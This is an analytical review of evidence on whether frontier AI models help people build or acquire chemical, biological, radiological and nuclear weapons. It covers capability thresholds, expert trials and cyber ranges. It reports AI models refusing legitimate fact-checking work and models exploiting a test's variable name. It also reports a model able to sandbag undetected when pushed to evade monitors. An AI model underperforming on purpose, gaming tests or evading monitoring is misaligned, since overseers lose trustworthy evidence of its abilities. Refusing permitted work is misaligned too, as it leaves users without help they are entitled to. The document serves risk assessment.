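Historical evidence strongly supports this view. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes how the Soviet Union transferred its anthrax weapon from the institute that designed it to a factory in Kazakhstan. The factory's staff had detailed protocols and samples, but they could not produce the weapon until the designers came to work beside them. The transfer took five years. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that some of the missing knowledge belonged to no individual, because teams develop ways of working that no single member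 fully understands. Turning an agent into a weapon also involves several further stages, each of which needs different skills. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* gives the example of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose attempted anthrax attack harmed nobody even though the cult had an estimated $1 billion and its own doctors and microbiologists.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's strongest point about AI is that people without training cannot tell when a model is wrong. The recount of the cloning task fits this well, because the models gave bad advice and many of the beginners acted on it.

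By contrast, Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and several SecureBio colleagues (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that people can learn to handle liquids or work cleanly in days with supervision and weeks without it, but need years to learn to diagnose an undocumented failure. In their view, the simplest route to misuse needs only the easier skills. Large numbers of people already have those skills. US institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and some 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, an international competition in engineering biology.

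In a 2025 RAND paper, which *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* summarises, Brent and McKelvey go further and propose dropping the presumption that tacit knowledge is required. They argue that much of what people call tacit can be split into smaller abilities that a model could put into words. Their main example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian terrorist, who had no scientific training but taught himself from the internet to make a bomb and solved unexpected problems along the way.

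The historical examples on both sides are inconclusive. The Soviet factory was trying to manufacture a weapon on an industrial scale, which is harder than producing a small amount of something contagious. Breivik succeeded, but an unknown number of others tried and gave up, and his work was chemistry rather than biology. Olvera explains that biology is less forgiving in at least one way, because a trace of contamination in a culture can multiply until it takes over.

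The trial is better evidence, and its results partly support both views. Experts had expected cell culture to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet 55% of the beginners managed it with only the internet, which supports Jia and colleagues on basic skills. More than four fifths of each group failed to produce the virus, even though the organisers supplied the correct DNA, but some of those people never got far enough to attempt it. The cloning errors support Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's claim that beginners can't catch their mistakes, but they were errors in written, checkable knowledge, which newer models are most likely to get right. Repeating the trial with 2026 models would be a fairly clear test of the two views. If cloning improved and virus production did not, the case for a barrier of hands-on skill would be much stronger.

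Automation could also reduce the need for hands-on laboratory expertise. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes three experiments in which a laboratory robot correctly assembled DNA by following scripts from OpenAI's o4-mini-high. Olvera accepts that general-purpose laboratory robots could eventually make this expertise transferable, but notes that experts must calibrate today's automated systems for each new kind of work.

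### The developers' verdicts

Developers have to decide whether a model has reached a threshold using whatever evidence exists when the model is ready. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 in the model's September 2026 system card. The company first applied this level of safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold as it was then worded. OpenAI first treated a system as High in biology in July 2025, with ChatGPT agent. It said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help novices but preferred to be cautious. It treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same way a month later.

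"We cannot rule it out" is a much weaker statement than "we found that it helps". Benchmarks no longer give the reassurance they once did, so developers can hardly avoid making the weaker statement about any leading model. A CB-1 or High verdict based on that statement is therefore poor evidence that a beginner could build a weapon with the model. It also adds little to the test scores and trials, since it is based on them.

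Caution is still a defensible policy. METR notes in its essay that good safeguards take months to develop, so a company that waited for a trial to prove the danger would lack adequate protection while it built them. But caution also hinders legitimate users. When Turner used AI agents to check the facts in the review of biosecurity research, nearly every model refused at some point because of the subject, and Turner finished the job by hand.

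### Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons

Almost all of this evidence is about biology. For chemical weapons, developers rely heavily on multiple-choice questions. Reflection tested Beam's chemical knowledge with the chemistry part of a public benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, and acknowledged that a high score does not by itself demonstrate an ability to develop or use such weapons. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) also uses this benchmark, which has 1,273 questions on biology, 408 on chemistry, and no section on radiological or nuclear weapons. Amazon added the Virology Capabilities Test for biology. For chemistry, it added a set of questions about images, partly to check whether the model refused dangerous requests.

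No one seems to have published a chemical equivalent of the 2025 laboratory trial. Active Site says researchers could extend its method to other skills, including chemical synthesis.

The study by Gupta and colleagues is the main public source that covers all four kinds of weapon with human participants. Experts estimated the chance that each plan written or revised with the model would lead to the successful delivery of a weapon. The study averaged the estimates in several ways and reported the lowest average.

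| Weapon | Estimated chance of delivery | Material uplift? |
|---|---|---|
| Radiological | 23% | Yes |
| Chemical | 11% | No |
| Nuclear | 8% | No |
| Biological | 7% | No |

The order is nearly the reverse of the attention each kind of weapon receives. In the chemical exercise, the model did not improve the science, but it came close to the threshold for improving the practical side of plans that participants had already drafted. The nuclear exercise was about obtaining and moving material, so its result is little evidence of whether the model could help build a nuclear device. All the percentages are experts' guesses about written plans, and they describe one model before its developer added safeguards.

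## Designing new weapons and gaining access to existing ones

Trials with beginners cannot show whether a model could help design a weapon that nobody has made before. CB-2 and OpenAI's Critical threshold cover that ability, mostly when used by well-funded teams and trained experts. By early December 2026, neither company had judged any of its models to have reached its threshold for novel biological weapons. Both assessments rest on small exercises with scientists and on harmless stand-in problems. There is hardly any direct evidence on whether models could help people gain access to existing weapons, the first item in the 2023 definition.

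### Why testers use experts and harmless problems

Testing whether a model can design a new weapon is difficult because there is no answer key, as there is for questions about known techniques. Only building the weapon would fully prove that the design works, and that would be illegal and dangerous. Even an untested design could be hazardous if it was good, so testers would have to keep a successful result secret. They therefore set harmless problems that need similar skills, such as protecting a crop from an imaginary disease. They recruit experts because someone has to judge the new ideas, and because the thresholds concern how much a model helps people who are already capable.

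As with knowledge tests, low scores on a stand-in problem are more informative than high ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes this argument about a task in which the model predicts how small changes affect a human protein. The task is more constrained than inventing something new, so a model that does badly at it is probably not close to the Critical threshold.

### The exercises with Claude

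Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. It is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, which anyone can use, but has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic invites organisations doing biomedical or security work to apply for access (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results of the expert exercise from the model's system card. Participants had 16 hours to work on one of two scenarios, with 16 people on each. One scenario was about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), and the other was about rare-earth elements. A team with bacteriophage expertise wrote the highest-rated report. No report produced with this model or an earlier one has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

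The graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days. Their estimate for Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. Sixteen hours is two working days, so if the teams with Opus 5.5 had the same time limit, the implied speed-ups are:

15 ÷ 2 = 7.5 times as fast with Mythos 5.2

8.4 ÷ 2 = 4.2 times as fast with Opus 5.5

Most participants said the model had made a large difference, and 13 of the 16 in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of the 16 in the rare-earth scenario said they could not have finished in time without it. These are participants' impressions and estimates, not a comparison with teams that had no model. They also describe how fast participants produced their plans, which graders considered largely unfeasible.

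Speed could still matter to a team that can tell good ideas from bad ones, because the team could go through more ideas. Mythos 5.2 was weakest at that kind of judgement. Its system card describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as relying on papers with only shallow relevance or overrating the novelty of a minor variation. The card rates the model as highly capable at literature review and computational analysis.

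Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. In September, it had concluded the same about the model's predecessor, Claude Mythos 5.1, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement, poor technical calibration and mistakes that only someone with considerable expertise would catch. The mistakes are the best reason for the verdict, because CB-2 is about replacing a scarce specialist, and a team would still need one to check the model's work.

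By contrast, one exercise with Mythos 5.1 suggests that a model can stand in for specialist knowledge. Five teams, each pairing a PhD-level biologist with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Two teams had specialists in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell the specialists' submissions from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic accepted the organisers' interpretation that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise in this scenario.

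There were only five teams, so the failure to find a difference is weak evidence that there was none. The specialists were also not the world-leading figures that CB-2 describes. Even so, this result bears more directly on the threshold than any knowledge test does, and it is the least reassuring result in the September card.

Anthropic also asked experts to rate Mythos 5.1's help with catastrophic scenarios from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert could give. The biologists' median rating was 2, and those who had tested both models rated it no higher than the earlier Mythos 5. Two chemists compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. With so few raters and such disagreement, replacing one of them could change the results. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that most of the case for the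 determination depends on the model's failures in such exercises.

In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not reach CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models. It also said that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced threat actors. That sounds close to the February wording of CB-2, although that wording set a higher bar for harm, which Mythos 5 might not have met. The May wording requires more help from the model, which made it easier to defend the judgment that Mythos 5 did not reach CB-2.

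Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably did not reach the threshold, but asks what result would have. Nobody has said whether a feasibility score of 5 would be enough, or 30 days of saved work, or a generalist team that beat every specialist. This is a strong objection, because a company without a stated limit can dismiss each small improvement in turn. Mowshowitz also doubts that this evaluation method would give advance warning if somebody found a way around the models' current weaknesses.

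*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes that developers keep CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and add warning levels between them, defined by how far a model reduces particular bottlenecks. Anthropic already acts before a model reaches CB-2, since it restricted access to the dual-use research abilities of Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. Published warning levels would let outsiders see what prompted such restrictions. The levels would still need numerical thresholds, but "generalists match specialists in a trial of 30 teams" is easier to agree on in advance than the point at which a model replaces a world-leading expert.

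### Why OpenAI has not rated a model Critical in biology

OpenAI relies more on automated tests. It considers creative ideas and the design of new pathogens important bottlenecks on the way to Critical. It measures pathogen design with stand-in tasks that use data from real experiments, and three of these tasks use unpublished results. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, missed the provisional threshold on all four current tasks. The table gives its best score on each task, counting scores from a version without safeguards.

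| Stand-in task | GPT-6 Astra | Threshold | Previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether variants of a gene-therapy virus assemble properly | 0.528 | 0.600 | 0.529 |
| How mutations change a human protein's function | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| How well certain viruses enter animal cells | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Which mutations appear as bacterial viruses evolve (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 | Not given |

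In the last task, the model gives a probability to every mutation that could appear next. Its score is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to those that did appear. If OpenAI used natural logarithms and averaged over the mutations, which is the usual practice, the gap between score and threshold means:

e<sup>12.58 − 9.40</sup> = e<sup>3.18</sup> ≈ 24

The model assigned the real mutations about one twenty-fourth of the probability needed to meet the threshold, so it fell far short. OpenAI set the thresholds after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, but says that setting them was difficult and that it expects to revise them.

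Test design can also be flawed. OpenAI is retiring an older test in which the model had to find the one protein out of five that would bind to a target. The test didn't specify that only one would bind, but some versions of the model from partway through training inferred this from a variable name in the test's software.

The newer GPT-6.2 Astra has the same High rating in biology. SecureBio tested it independently and found no distinct step change in biological capability. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a more open-ended approach that OpenAI also tried. Two leading experts in pandemic science used a version without safeguards to look for non-public, sensitive information about existing and novel threats. They kept their prompts short and general to imitate a non-specialist looking for dangerous ideas. They concluded that the model "shows weakness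 in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation" and struggled to combine known concepts into anything new.

This agrees with reports from Anthropic's testers, both experts and generalists, that Mythos 5.1 rarely produced new ideas and kept returning to the same design however they prompted it. But the Critical threshold is about experts, and OpenAI's pilot didn't imitate how they would use a model. Its short prompts measured what the model offers unasked, whereas an expert would bring ideas and ask for help with the difficult parts. Scientists on Anthropic's staff who tried a similar exercise said they had to draw on their own expertise to get useful answers. A fuller version of the pilot would let the experts use everything they know.

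Critical also covers a model that completes the whole production cycle by itself. To test for this, Sequitur Research put GPT-6.2 Astra in charge of a simulated laboratory and asked it to modify three harmless organisms and check the results, a task that would take weeks in a real one. The model had to design the experiment, operate the instruments and recover from mistakes without further guidance. OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be worrying.

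All these verdicts depend on low scores, and a model can score low by deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag without detection when pushed to evade its monitors, although OpenAI had no evidence that the model did so unprompted in the biology tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of the newer model's system card, Mowshowitz (2026) names sandbagging as a worry and doubts that GPT-6.2 Astra deserves a Critical rating in biology, but is not confident that it doesn't. That seems about right, because the evidence is against a Critical rating, but part of it would look the same if a capable model were hiding its ability.

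### General models that run specialised tools

Biologists also use specialized AI models, called biological design tools, for tasks such as predicting a protein's shape or proposing new sequences. These tools can do things that a chatbot cannot do unaided, but they are awkward to use for anyone who isn't a computational biologist. A general model that can choose a tool, run it and interpret the output could remove that obstacle, even if it couldn't design anything itself.

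Testing an AI model and a biological design program separately can miss what they could do together. One of the tests that OpenAI is retiring compared GPT-6 Astra's DNA designs with those of Ledidi, a free design program. The model won only 11% of the comparisons, far below the 90% that OpenAI had treated as a warning sign. But a model that simply ran Ledidi should have roughly tied with it, so the low score is weak evidence of what the model could do with the program.

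OpenAI's bacterial virus task comes closer, because the model could use three families of specialised biology models as well as standard analysis software. The model still fell well short of the threshold, so good tools are evidently not enough. A model also has to know which tool suits the problem and when to distrust the tool's output, and poor calibration is a weakness that Anthropic's testers keep finding.

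Agents are also getting better at building biological AI tools. SecureBio gave GPT-6.2 Astra published papers about such tools and asked it to recreate the tools independently. A version without safeguards reached between 78% and 107% of the published performance, depending on the task. GPT-6 Astra had averaged 83% and GPT-5.6 Sol 69%. If an agent can rebuild a tool from a paper, keeping the tool private offers less protection than developers might expect. Withholding the training data may work better, because an agent cannot recreate laboratory measurements from a paper.

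When a general model runs a design tool, it is unclear which of them the capability belongs to. The model adds little for a team that already has the tool and someone to run it, but it may add nearly everything the tool can do for a team that has neither. CB-2 counts what a team can accomplish "using the model", with the AI of 2023 as an example of the baseline, so a design tool released in 2025 would count towards a new model's uplift. This is sensible because the harm is the same whichever program did the design. A general model could therefore reach CB-2 because somebody else released a better tool, which is a reason to repeat the tests after the model's launch.

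### Anthropic's five cases

In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases of worrying biological research by people using its models. The company said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*). Because these users were trained, the cases are more relevant to novel weapons than trials with students are.

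Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, cautioned that the cases do not show that a weapons programme exists. Much research on dangerous pathogens is dual-use, so "could support" describes a possible use of the work, not its purpose. The cases also do not measure uplift, because nobody knows what the scientists would have achieved without Claude. They do show that people with relevant training bring sensitive work to general-purpose models, so the kind of users assumed in CB-2 exist. Anthropic can only report what it detects on its own service, and the developer of an open-weight model would usually not see such use.

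### Gaining access to existing weapons

A model could gain access to an existing weapon by breaking into the computers that control it, or by buying or stealing the weapon or its ingredients. A military could also hand over control voluntarily. These routes require such different abilities that a test result for one is almost no evidence about the others.

The best-known test of buying is described in OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4. A tester connected the model to chemistry and search tools and used it to look for purchasable alternatives to a known compound, with a leukaemia drug as a harmless example. The model found candidates, but it was the tester who tried to order one. The supplier asked for a university or laboratory address, which the tester, a researcher, was well placed to give. The exercise therefore mainly tested the model's ability to search. An agent that can use a web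 browser could now fill in the order form itself, but it would still face the supplier's checks, and somebody would have to take delivery.

Like the nuclear exercise by Gupta and colleagues, later tests cover only planning. Anthropic's tests for CB-1 include long tasks in which a model designs a process for acquiring a pathogen. Such tests don't measure whether a model could get past a suspicious salesperson or a guard. To steal a finished weapon, a model would also have to hire or persuade people at the site. Researchers could safely test how far an agent gets with a real purchase if the supplier cooperated and the goods were harmless.

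Of the possible routes to acquiring weapons, models have improved most at breaking into computer systems. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Both models took over a hardened, simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. Nobody had deliberately planted a way in, so the models had to do original security research. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. OpenAI rates both models Critical in cybersecurity. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used web browser and built a working attack on the official release after 41 hours in total.

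The institute's result is far from showing that such a model could also take over a missile battery. The models it tested had their safeguards off, faced no active defenders and had extra starting access because of a setup error. A company network runs mostly on common software, which is well covered in models' training data. Weapons often use specialised equipment with little public documentation, and some have no connection to the internet. Even a model that controlled a weapon's computer might be unable to fire it without a person's authorisation or a physical key. When the security firm Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI on real software and hardware, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges but did not successfully attack any fully hardened target.

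However, weapons may not be well defended. The US Government Accountability Office's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) reported that military testers had routinely found serious vulnerabilities in nearly all the weapon systems then under development. In one case, two people gained full control of a system within a day. The testers were skilled humans working with permission, and the systems may have improved since, but the results give reason not to assume that a weapon is harder to hack than a company. An intruder could also do harm without firing a weapon, for instance by disabling an air defence system during a crisis.

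No one appears to have published a test of whether a frontier model can gain access to a weapons system. One reason may be that the subject falls between cyber-offence, which the 2023 paper lists as a separate capability, and the work of developers' weapons teams, which concentrate on biology. Governments would also have good reason to keep any results secret. The lack of public results is therefore not evidence that models would fail.

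A model that a military has connected to its weapons already has access to them, so testing whether it could break in would miss the danger. The danger depends on how the model is inclined to behave, what it is allowed to do without a person's approval, and whether its operators can stop it. The alignment evaluations described in the 2023 paper would assess the first of these, and the other two depend on the military's own rules.
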